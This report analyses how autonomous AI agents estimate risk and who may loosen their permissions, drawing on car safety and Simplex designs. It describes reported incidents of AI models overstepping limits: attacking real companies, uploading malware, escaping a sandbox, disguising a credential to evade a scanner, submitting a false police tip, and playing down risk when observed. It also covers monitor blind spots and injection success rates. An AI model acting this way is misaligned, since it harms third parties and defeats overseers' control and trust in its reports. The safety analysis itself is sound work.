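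Waymo's cars waited by default. One car waiting briefly at a junction is a nuisance, but dozens can block an ambulance. A fleet's default therefore has to be safe when many vehicles use it at once, and the same applies to software agents. If a thousand agents pause halfway through an update because the same service has failed, they may cause an outage even if each pause is sensible on its own.

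## How does a self-made risk estimate go wrong?

Engineers can in principle correct an overconfident agent by comparing its estimates with what happened and adjusting them. This doesn't fix some errors, because they appear mainly when the estimate matters most. For example, spray can blind the sensor meant to measure it, and an agent may judge a risk well until doing so would stop it from finishing its task.

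### When the danger hides itself

In the heavy-rain example, the car meets 0.1 obstructions a minute, its main controller fails 20% of the time, and its emergency braking fails 10% of the time. Multiplying the three gives 0.002 collisions a minute, but only if the two safeguards fail independently. Suppose that they fail together 8% of the time, because spray from a truck blinds the cameras and the radar at once. The rate is then

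0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008 collisions a minute

which is four times the estimate. For an hour's drive, the chance of at least one collision is 38% instead of 11%. An engineer who tested each safeguard separately would find nothing wrong, since the controller still fails 20% of the time and the braking 10%. But the braking now fails in 40% of the cases where the controller has already failed, which are the cases where the car needs it.

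If a shared fault can disable both safeguards, multiplying their failure rates can understate the risk by a larger factor when the safeguards are more reliable. Two safeguards can't fail together more often than the more reliable one fails. In heavy rain, joint failures could therefore reach 10%, five times the 2% that multiplication gives. In clear weather, with failure rates of 5% and 2%, they could reach 2%, 20 times the product of 0.1%.

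Hartsell and colleagues gave the two safeguards in their simulated car different sensors, but both act through the same software for steering, throttle and brakes, so a fault in that software could disable both.

The best way to correct the arithmetic is to measure how often the second safeguard fails when the first has already failed. In the example, this would give 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.008, the correct rate, without assuming that the safeguards fail independently. Hartsell and colleagues' procedure for emergency braking comes close, since it counts how often a collision follows once the car is approaching an obstruction too fast. However, measurements from a simulator can reveal only the shared faults that its programmers included.

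The risk estimator also needs to be separate from whatever is failing. If the car measures rain with a camera that the rain has blinded, it may classify the weather as clear and estimate 0.0001 collisions a minute when the true rate is 80 times higher.

The rain figures are invented, but there is direct evidence of the same problem in language-model agents. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions for each exercise stated that the model had no internet access, but it did because someone had misconfigured the environment. The false statement both made the exercises dangerous, because the models could treat real systems as practice targets, and gave the models a reason to rate their attacks as harmless.

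A reviewer can repeat the agent's mistake. Anthropic examined three of the incidents in depth and tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning. These monitors would have missed the most serious incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Claude Code's reviewer, which doesn't receive the agent's explanations, would have blocked only two of the three incidents, so hiding the explanations isn't a complete remedy either.

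Anthropic got better results from monitors that detect the breach itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This check doesn't depend on whether the model believes the internet is real.

### Hazards that the model leaves out

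The risk estimate in ReSonAte's demonstration car covers only collisions with pedestrians and other vehicles. Hartsell and colleagues assume that engineers have identified all potential hazards before drawing the diagrams. If the car approaches a flooded underpass on a clear morning, its estimate stays at the clear-weather value because the formula doesn't account for deep water.

Omissions like these distort low estimates the most. Suppose that hazards missing from the model cause 0.0005 accidents a minute in any weather. In heavy rain, the car estimates 0.002 accidents a minute when the true rate is 0.0025, so its estimate is only 20% too low. But in clear weather, when the car allows itself the highest speed, it estimates 0.0001 and the true rate is 0.0006, six times the estimate.

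A list of forbidden actions can have the same gap. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page mentioned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

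Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that its instructions forbade logins, new accounts, purchases, personal details and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions" in general. A reviewer that checked the tip against this list could easily have allowed it, since submitting the form deleted nothing and cost nothing. The harm would have come from detectives acting on false information, but the police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it.

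Developers can overlook hazards in their own testing too. Before the security incidents, Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its intended limits. Its first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 records of runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The search left out a group of runs that also had access, one of which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records for signs of a connection, such as public network addresses, including records where it expected none. It found no further incident of similar severity. Searching everywhere for signs of a problem takes more computing than searching only the likely places, but it depends less on guessing correctly where the problem is.

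No method can list every hazard in advance. A designer can still add a fixed allowance for unknown hazards, so that the estimate never falls close to zero, and make the agent more cautious in unfamiliar situations. ReSonAte's monitors already measure how far camera images differ from training images, although a flooded road may look much like a wet one. Near misses are probably more informative. If many occur while the estimate is low, the model is missing something, even if nobody yet knows what.

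### Pressure to finish the task

Trębacz and colleagues argue that training agents to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. They give this as a reason to have a separate model decide on approvals. Their argument is only about incentives, but several reports from 2026 describe agents treating approval boundaries this way.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, whereas this one often kept trying. In one test, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox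 and then submitted its results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI soon withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and went on to use it.

In another case, the model tried to recover other participants' private solutions, and a scanner blocked the attempt after detecting a login credential. The model disguised the credential to get past the scanner and tried again, disclosing this purpose both to the user and in its reasoning. A more accurate risk estimate would probably not have helped, because the model had identified the restriction and did not treat it as a reason to stop.

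Anthropic found similar behaviour on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, groups the cases into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form, as in Philadelphia
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a web tool

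In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company doesn't say how many incidents it found or what share of runs they represent. The report is therefore direct evidence that the behaviour occurs, but not of how common it is.

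In one much harsher test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise with internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. The model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%, and very little ordinary work resembles a hacking exercise.

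Milder versions turn up in ordinary work. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. The workaround was a sensible response to a technical fault, but it would have made a private document public.

### How the task can change the estimate

These agents got past limits, but their estimates of the risk may have been right. In one incident in Anthropic's September assessment, Claude Mythos 5's estimate changed as it worked. Its task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company, but it reached the real internet and uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside computers installed it, all probably belonging to security companies that test new software in isolation.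 One leaked its login details, and the model used them to get into a real company's database. The model wrote throughout that it was in a simulation.

To test whether the model could have judged the evidence more accurately, Anthropic showed separate copies of it the pieces of evidence from the run, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly described the evidence as real only about 1% of the time during the run. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the copies had to answer the question and the original model could ignore it, as it did 27% of the time. But the original model described the evidence as part of the simulation 72% of the time, which the copies' judgements hardly support.

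The model also acknowledged the risk less often as its commitment grew. Anthropic replayed the run, paused it at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after deciding to upload the software, the model acknowledged that they might in as many as 88% of its answers. About 180 actions later, it did so in around 15%, and by the time it published the software, in close to zero.

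In one replay, the researchers asked the model for the probability that the target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead, it dismissed the 5% as a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2%. Across the replays in which the model had admitted some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time when asked why it was going ahead, and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

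Under the act-or-ask rule, a 5% chance of attacking a real target is acceptable only if the attack would be at most 20 times as bad as stopping. At 1%, the limit is 100 times. Stopping would have left an exercise unfinished, while publishing malicious software could have harmed anyone who installed it. Even the lowest estimate didn't justify going ahead, so the model failed both to estimate the risk correctly and to apply the rule.

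Another experiment separates these two failures. Anthropic added stronger signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to the upload. The model then noted that the internet might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the connection led to the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and in 22% of those replays the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

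A reminder of the limits also works, but it wears off quickly. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Model turns between reminder and action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 0 | 90% |

A limit stated once at the start of a long job may therefore have little effect by the time it matters. Repeating it just before each consequential action takes little effort, but even then the model carried on in a tenth of the replays.

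Letting the agent give up seems more promising. In another of the incidents, an internal research model lost contact with its practice target, went looking for it, and ended up attacking unrelated companies. Anthropic reran the situation with instructions that let the model end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When the replay started at the moment the target disappeared, the model gave up within four turns every time. But when it started later, while the model was already debating whether the internet was real, the model gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. So the agent has to have the option to give up before it has invested much effort in an alternative.

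OpenAI paused access to its long-running model after the incidents. It then trained the model to retain instructions over long runs and added a monitor that watches the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI rated all the actions they missed as low-severity. In one of these, though, the model tried to end every process it could on a machine, and did no damage because the command timed out. OpenAI has since restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention.

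In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the results are weaker evidence of how they would behave on the real internet.

### Permission that the user never gave

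A reviewer can estimate the harm correctly and still approve an action it should block because it misjudges whether the user agreed to it. Most of the misses Anthropic examined in auto mode were of this kind. One user had written "clean up the PR" about a set of proposed code changes, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite a shared history. Other users had approved a similar action once, and the reviewer treated that as approval of the next one.

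This is direct evidence from real work, but there isn't much of it. Auto mode's 17% miss rate is only about nine cases, so "most" may mean five or six.

Part of the error is treating consent as a yes-or-no question, when the same remark can be good enough evidence for one action and not for another. Suppose the reviewer is 95% sure that "clean up the PR" covers an action. If the action is renaming a file, and a mistake would be five times as bad as asking, the reviewer needs to be at least 80% sure, so the agent can go ahead. If the action is overwriting the shared history, and a mistake would be 50 times as bad as asking, the reviewer needs to be at least 98% sure, so the agent should ask.

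Agents can make this mistake without a reviewer. In one of the security incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the model could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target's. The model then downloaded user data and deleted records. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. In the original incident, it had correctly judged that the target was real, and asking about authorisation would probably have prevented the harm.

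The usual remedy is to require more specific consent for more harmful actions, as auto mode now does by having the user describe the exact action. A designer could also limit each approval to one target and set it to expire. Anthropic has tried to correct the reviewer's judgement by rewording its instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A stricter reading of consent blocks more actions that users did ask for.

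Hostile text in a web page or file can also make an action look safer, or better authorised, than it is. In the Trajectory Labs tests, 5.83% of such attacks still succeeded against Codex with its automatic reviewer.

### Small risks that add up

An agent can stay within its risk limit at every step and still be likely to cause harm over a whole job. Suppose it may take any action with less than a 1% chance of harm, and it takes 1,000 actions with a chance of 0.1% each. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one harm is

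1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

Each estimate is correct, but the agent makes the mistake of comparing each one with the limit separately. To keep the risk of the whole job at 1%, the agent would need an average risk of about 0.001% per action, a hundred times lower.

If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with a 0.1% risk of harm, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 63%, assuming the risks are independent. If the risks all come from a single possible misunderstanding, such as having the wrong folder, that chance is only 0.1%, but the misunderstanding would make all 1,000 actions harmful. The expected number of harmful actions is one in both cases, so a limit on expected harm is safer than a limit on the chance that something goes wrong.

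An agent could keep a running total and escalate when it reaches a limit. With a limit of 1% and actions at 0.1% each, it would have to ask after every ten actions, or 100 times during the job. That is far too often, given how quickly people stop reading permission prompts. The total becomes more useful if it counts only harm that nobody could undo. Say that 990 of the actions are edits and that version control can recover 99% of any damage, while the other ten are irreversible. The expected loss, counted in unrecovered harms, is then

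990 × 0.001 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.001 = 0.02

instead of 1. An agent with a limit of 0.01 would need to ask about twice.

A running total misses harm that comes from the combination of steps. OpenAI's example is the disguised credential, where each step could look acceptable alone but the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. Its remedy is the monitor that reviews the whole course of the work. The evidence for this kind of accumulation is direct, but it consists of individual cases rather than a measured rate.

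Repeated chances can also help an agent correct its mistake. The internal research model eventually recognised a real company and stopped its attack. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within a hundred actions 43% of the time. But if it kept going for the same reason each time, it might never stop. Anthropic says it doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

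### Rewards for low estimates

A system that gives an agent more freedom when it reports less risk can teach it to under-report. Suppose that, during training, an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task alone and 0.8 for finishing it after asking a question. It faces an action with a 5% chance of harm, and loses 20 points if the trainers detect harm. If it reports 5%, it has to ask, and earns 0.8. If it reports 0.5%, it can act alone, and on average earns

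1 − 0.05 × 20 × d = 1 − d

where *d* is the share of harms that the trainers detect. Under-reporting therefore pays if they detect fewer than one harm in five. The agent doesn't need to intend any deception, because training reinforces whatever reports happen to earn more.

Trainers could counter this by also rewarding accurate estimates, but that reward may need a large weight. They could use the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. Reporting the true probability gives the best average score, but when the true risk is 5%, reporting zero makes the average worse by only 0.0025. If the trainers detect no harm, acting alone earns an extra 0.2 points, so the Brier score would need a weight of 80 to cancel that advantage.

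An agent can learn to underestimate risk when its trainers miss some of the harm it causes. If they detect only a fifth of harms, an action with a 5% risk appears to have a 1% risk, and the agent scores best by reporting 1%. Trainers therefore need to inspect a random sample of actions closely, including some that appeared to go well. It would also help to have a separate model estimate the risk, and to reward that model independently of whether the task gets done.

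The evidence that rewarding low risk estimates makes them less accurate is mostly indirect. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when told that the answer would stay private. This suggests that its reports depend partly on who will read them. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an earlier Anthropic experiment, published in November 2025, in which a model trained on coding tasks began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do either. Neither result shows that rewarding low estimates makes them less accurate.

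Anthropic also checked whether training caused Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Examples appeared in the training runs but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the tasks did not directly reward such reasoning. Adding training tasks aimed at good behaviour reduced it. These results are somewhat reassuring about present training, but they may not apply if an agent's freedom depends on the risk estimate it reports. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, let only one earn more freedom by giving low estimates, and compare both copies' estimates with the harm that followed.

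### Too much caution

Most of these remedies make a system more careful, and they can make it too careful. A car that brakes for shadows is more likely to be hit by other drivers, and Waymo's waiting cars blocked an ambulance. With software agents, the main danger of too much caution is that people turn off the protection.

Trębacz and colleagues describe this happening with Codex. Frustrated users switched to full access, in which no sandbox or reviewer stops a harmful action. Others wrote rules that let whole classes of commands run outside the sandbox. A sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which in practice permits almost anything. One user had permanently approved a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its protections off.

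Claude Code users did much the same. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules were broad enough to cover nearly any command. These figures are direct evidence of behavior, but users may have written the rules as much for convenience as in response to the number of prompts.

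A stricter check can prevent less harm overall if it leads more people to turn it off. Suppose one check stops 95% of dangerous actions but interrupts people so often that 40% of them disable it, while another stops 83% and only 10% disable it. If both groups of users face the same dangers, the strict check prevents 57% of the harm and the lenient one prevents 75%. These numbers are invented, but a developer could count how many users disable each version.

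OpenAI made the first safeguards for its long-running model deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt less. That order seems reasonable, because the company could observe false alarms while access was still limited. But users notice a needless interruption immediately, while a harmful action that a check let through may go unnoticed for months, as the false police tip did. A developer who adjusts the threshold mainly in response to complaints will therefore tend to make the check too permissive. To avoid this, the developer can regularly insert harmless copies of dangerous requests and measure how many the check still stops.

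## Who should be able to loosen the limits?

Restricting an agent by mistake usually wastes some time, but giving it too much freedom can lead to the loss of a database. Who can loosen an agent's limits therefore matters more than who can tighten them. The agent could set its own limits, or a separate reviewer could set them. The limits could also adapt within fixed outer bounds. Or the agent could tighten its limits alone but need outside evidence to loosen them.

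A hypothetical request shows how these arrangements differ. A user tells an agent to "delete our old cloud storage". The company keeps its files in 40 buckets (cloud storage containers), which can't be recovered once deleted. Nobody has changed anything in 12 of them for a year. Eleven of those hold leftover files from finished projects, and the other holds accounting records that the company will need for a tax audit.

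### The agent sets its own limits

An agent that sets its own limits has the most context because it can open the files, and it doesn't have to wait for anyone. If it notices invoices in a storage bucket, it can leave that bucket alone. This prevents mistakes that a second look would catch, with almost no extra work.

But an agent that assumes unchanged files are unwanted will rate deleting the accounting records as safe. Suppose this happens in one clean-up out of 20.

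The agent might also loosen a limit because the limit blocks its task. If it can only read the buckets, it could give itself permission to delete them. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude had to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked the attempt. Auto mode's default rules also block an agent from changing its own permission settings, since otherwise its real limits would be the loosest settings it could give itself.

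### A separate reviewer sets them

A reviewer isn't under pressure to finish the clean-up. Auto mode's default rules list mass deletion of cloud storage as an action to block, and the user hasn't named any bucket, so the reviewer should stop the command. The agent would then have to ask the user about specific buckets, and they might recognise the accounts.

If the reviewer misses 17% of such mistakes, as auto mode's did in March, the company loses its records in about one in 120 clean-ups instead of one in 20. That assumes the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the agent's, which they may not be. The reviewer could take the user's request to delete old storage as consent to delete all 12 buckets. A reviewer that doesn't receive the agent's tool outputs also can't learn that one bucket contains invoices. The company also pays for the extra computing and has to deal with false alarms.

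Software can guarantee that a review takes place, but not that the reviewer's judgement is right. In *L3M* (2026), a design for the software that runs an agent, one model proposes a risky call and another model, which has no tools, judges it. By default, the system reviews every call to a tool whose effects can't be undone or confined. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a similar gate for changes that agents make to cloud infrastructure, and notes that the gate enforces the procedure while the assessment of what a change means stays probabilistic.

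### Fixed outer limits around adaptive ones

An administrator could instead give the agent a login that can move files to a recovery area for 30 days but can't delete anything permanently. The agent and the reviewer still choose the buckets, but the storage provider enforces the limit. If someone notices missing records within 30 days nine times out of ten, the company permanently loses records in about one clean-up out of 1,200. The limit also holds if a prompt injection fools both the agent and the reviewer, because neither has a login that can delete files permanently.

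*AgentKernel* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that create other agents. Policies can refuse actions within a fixed envelope but can't grant actions beyond it. The system also checks that a new agent's envelope fits inside its parent's. A badly written policy can therefore allow, at most, every action in the envelope.

Fixed limits protect only against harms that somebody foresaw. The company may not look for the accounting records until the audit, after the 30 days have passed. Moving a bucket can also break a program that still reads from it. The company pays for another month of storage, and a person has to step in when a permanent deletion is urgent, for example when a customer demands that their personal data be erased. Fixed limits also need upkeep. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that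 needs the network breaks the isolation.

### Tightening freely, loosening with evidence

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, state this rule formally. When a user grants permission, the grant fixes a ceiling *B*, the set of all effects the agent may ever cause under it. At time *t*, the agent's active permissions are

P(t) = P′(t) ∩ B

where P′(t) is the set of permissions proposed at that moment. The intersection removes anything above the ceiling. A proposal that only gives up permissions always takes effect. A proposal that adds permissions, or exchanges some for others, needs the kind of evidence that the grant specifies. Only a new grant from the user can change *B*.

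In the storage example, the ceiling might limit the agent to the 12 unchanged buckets, which it can at first only read. To delete a bucket, it needs confirmation from the bucket's registered owner. If it discovers that a program read from a bucket last week, it can immediately, without asking, give up any permission to delete that bucket. The owner of the accounting records refuses, so the agent doesn't delete them. The provider's access log would have been worse evidence than the owner's answer, because nobody had opened those records for a year either.

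The evidence for loosening a limit has to come from outside the agent, because the agent could get it wrong or produce it under an attacker's influence. Zhang and Zhang accept that an agent's own test results and track record can make loosening more reliable on average. But if loosening relies on that evidence, the ceiling is the only firm guarantee. Fifty successful clean-ups show that the agent usually recognises leftovers, but not that it would resist a planted file claiming that the accounts are abandoned.

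A grant can also stop being valid when circumstances change. In Zhang and Zhang's design, each grant lists the kinds of change under which it stays valid, and any other change suspends it, even if the next action is minor. Switching to a new model might suspend a grant. So might moving from inspecting buckets to deleting them, which raises the stakes even though the agent and its tools are the same.

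Zhang and Zhang prove that, under demanding conditions, no change in the agent can cause effects beyond what users have granted. An external monitor has to check every protected action, the agent must be unable to alter the monitor, and the monitor must know everything an action could do. If the monitor doesn't know that moving a bucket to a full recovery area erases what was already there, it would approve a move that permanently deletes data. They haven't yet measured how often grants would lapse needlessly or how often users would have to renew them. Users can reduce interruptions to useful work by setting a higher ceiling on what the agent may do, but the guarantee then rules out little.

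An approval can also go out of date while an action waits in a queue. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the agent's current authority a version number, which rises whenever the authority changes. Suppose the agent queues a deletion under version 41, and then new evidence shows that the bucket is in use. The agent's authority shrinks, the number becomes 42, and the storage gateway rejects the old request. Shajari tested the scheme only on simulated share trading, in which an agent that had been trading on its own could be limited to making recommendations after a market disruption.

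Designers disagree about who should judge the evidence. *Soei* (2026) proposes that coding agents earn more autonomy by meeting set targets in tests, and lose it automatically if their results get worse, for example because of a model upgrade. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), simple software may lower an agent's trust level after a serious failure, but only a person may raise it. Each skill has its own trust level, so a sales agent may be allowed to assess potential customers alone but not to negotiate their contracts. Requiring a person to approve every increase is slower, but it avoids giving an agent more autonomy just because it has learned to pass the test.

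An agent also needs to be careful when tightening its own limits. If it gives up its permissions after moving half the files in a storage bucket, a program may look for files in the wrong place. The agent should finish or reverse the move first.

The details of the tightening rule matter a great deal, as Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, found in simulations. Their policy scores an agent's readiness as

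g = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

and assigns it one of six levels of authority. If the score falls by more than 0.10 in a single step, the policy cuts the agent's authority immediately. To raise it by one level, the score must be at least 0.05 above the level's upper edge three times in a row.

When conditions worsened suddenly, the policy restricted the agent in the same step, two steps sooner than a policy that waited for three readings before changing the limits in either direction. When conditions worsened over 5 to 20 steps, the policy mostly failed, leaving the agent with more authority than its score justified for 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 steps of poor conditions, compared with about 10 under the slower policy. For example, a score that falls from 0.70 to 0.30, 0.02 at a time, should take the agent from level 4 to level 1, but no single drop is large enough to trigger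 the rule.

The obvious fix is to lower the agent's authority whenever its score is too low for its current level, even if the score fell gradually. Shihab and colleagues used synthetic data and attached no permissions to the levels, so their results show a flaw in the original rule but not how much harm the flaw would do.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers of aircraft and industrial machinery have long had to rely on components they can't fully verify. Their best-known solution is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. According to Crenshaw (2008), the paper shows how to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

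In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs: a fast one that nobody has managed to verify and a slow one that has been proven correct. The system runs the fast program, allows it to rearrange items but not to add, remove or alter any, and then checks in a single pass whether the result is in order. If the fast program is wrong or late, the slow one sorts the items instead, so the output is always correct.

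A flight controller is harder to check, because it may be impossible to tell whether its command is the best one. Simplex checks only whether the simple controller could still recover the aircraft afterwards. It rejects any command that might make the aircraft unstable and accepts the rest. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex, new normal controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws developed for the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

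The complex controller never decides when it gets control back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) assigns this to a separate decision module, which returns control once the system is safe and stable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "unlatched" designs, which return control as soon as the danger signal stops, from "latched" ones, which wait for a separate condition. That condition may be a fixed time, a particular position or a human operator's approval. A latched design thus follows a form of the rule that a system may tighten its limits at once but needs evidence to loosen them.

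Hobbs and colleagues describe how an automatic ground-collision avoidance system saved an F-16 in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It is latched, which means it holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is no longer on course to hit anything.

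The system's designers put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. The system waits until an alert pilot would already have acted, which tests with pilots showed was about 1.5 seconds before it was too late to avoid a collision. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch it off. Pilots can turn the system off or choose a smaller safety margin for low flying, so a person can still loosen the limits. The designers accepted this because pilots trusted the system more when they could turn it off.

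Simplex fails if something both controllers depend on breaks. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design guards only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash also stops the simple controller, the guarantee no longer holds. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) identifies two other difficulties, choosing when to switch controllers and avoiding a sudden jolt during the switch.

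Schneider and colleagues describe dynamic risk management with several layers instead of two controllers. Ideally, the adaptive outer layers work so well that the simple last layer almost never has to act, but safety still depends on that last layer. An error in an outer layer should then reduce only performance or comfort, as long as the last layer covers the hazard.

For the cloud storage, an equivalent last layer could use ordinary code to check reliably that a bucket has a recoverable copy before the agent deletes it. But no program can check whether anybody still wants the files the way it can check, in a single pass, whether a list is in order. Simplex can therefore guarantee that a deletion is recoverable, but not that the agent was right to make it.

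### What carries over from driving

Language-model agents differ from vehicles in ways that make some of these methods easier to use and others much harder:

| | Automated vehicle | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| How bounded is the setting? | Certain roads, speeds and weather | Whatever files, websites and tools it can reach |
| How do people measure harm? | Mainly collisions and injuries | Lost data, money, privacy or time, with no common unit |
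| How long does it have to decide? | Often seconds or less | Usually seconds, sometimes days |
| Is there a safe state? | Usually a safe place to stop, but reaching it takes time | Often leaving things alone, except halfway through a change |
| Can anyone undo an action? | Not a collision | Many edits, but not a leak or a deletion without a backup |
| Is anyone trying to deceive it? | Rarely | Often enough that designers must assume so |

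Requiring outside evidence before loosening limits should be easier for most software agents than for cars, because agents can usually wait longer. A car can't wait for such evidence before it brakes, but an agent can wait a day for a storage bucket's owner to reply, since the old files in it do little harm in the meantime.

Conditional safety certificates should also work for AI agents. An agent might be allowed to delete a bucket only if recovery is switched on and the bucket's owner has agreed, and software can check both conditions. Vanderbilt University's *Dynamic Assurance* describes its work on ReSonAte as testing whether guarantees made at design time still hold in current conditions. A monitor could similarly check that recovery is still on just before each deletion. The checks have to happen at different times. The user's wishes are best settled before the work starts, but whether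 a bucket is in use has to be checked just before deletion, because someone may start using it at any moment. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) makes a similar, more general argument against relying on any single layer of enforcement.

Simplex carries over only partly to AI agents. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), systems built on language models typically have neither a certified region in which the complex component may operate nor a verified fallback. For deletions, the region can be the buckets with recovery switched on, and the fallback can be doing nothing. Neither works for an email, because the agent can't undo sending it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the safe controller doesn't have to do everything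 the advanced one can. The fallback for a capable agent can therefore be as crude as a locked file.

Numerical risk estimates are the hardest part to carry over from vehicles to software agents. An engineer can count collisions in similar weather, but there is no obvious set of similar cases for "delete our old cloud storage", and the harms of losing data and leaking it don't combine into a single number. Estimation is harder still when an attacker is looking for the conditions in which a safeguard fails. Suppose a reviewer misses 1% of hostile commands in a test. An attacker who can run the same product privately could try 300 variations, and if the misses are independent, the chance of finding at least one that works is 95%. The attacker can then use that command against every customer, so the 1% miss rate is a poor measure of the risk.

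### Reviewers or sandboxes

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that a model reviews requests better than a person who approves them out of habit. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is the strongest evidence for this. Both companies also expect to give agents more freedom as models improve. Trębacz and colleagues found that more capable models are better at recognising risk and working out what the user intended. They hope that agents will eventually have the same permissions as employees, and wrote in April 2026 that this could happen as early as the end of that year.

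In March 2026, the software developer Simon Willison objected that AI-based protections against prompt injection are "non-deterministic by nature", and asked for coding agents to run in a robust sandbox by default. By default, auto mode let an agent install the packages listed in a project's requirements file. If the project doesn't fix the version of each package, the agent could install a compromised version. On the day Willison wrote, a supply-chain attack had hit the Python package LiteLLM.

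After Anthropic published its results in August, Willison agreed that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands it missed and asked for independent tests. He also described an attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. In it, a package's instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, but the download tool is malicious and sends out all the data it can find. He would rather agents had no access to data or tools that could do such harm. In 2026, he also began exploring "external sandboxes", which contain the code an agent executes but not the agent itself.

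Anthropic responds to concerns about prompt injection by citing the Trajectory Labs tests, in which no attack got past auto mode. The true success rate of similar attacks could still be as high as 4% if only the 72 scenarios count as independent, and not the repeated attempts at each. Trajectory Labs also optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models tested. The result is therefore a fair test of unfamiliar attacks, but an attacker could optimise against the current model.

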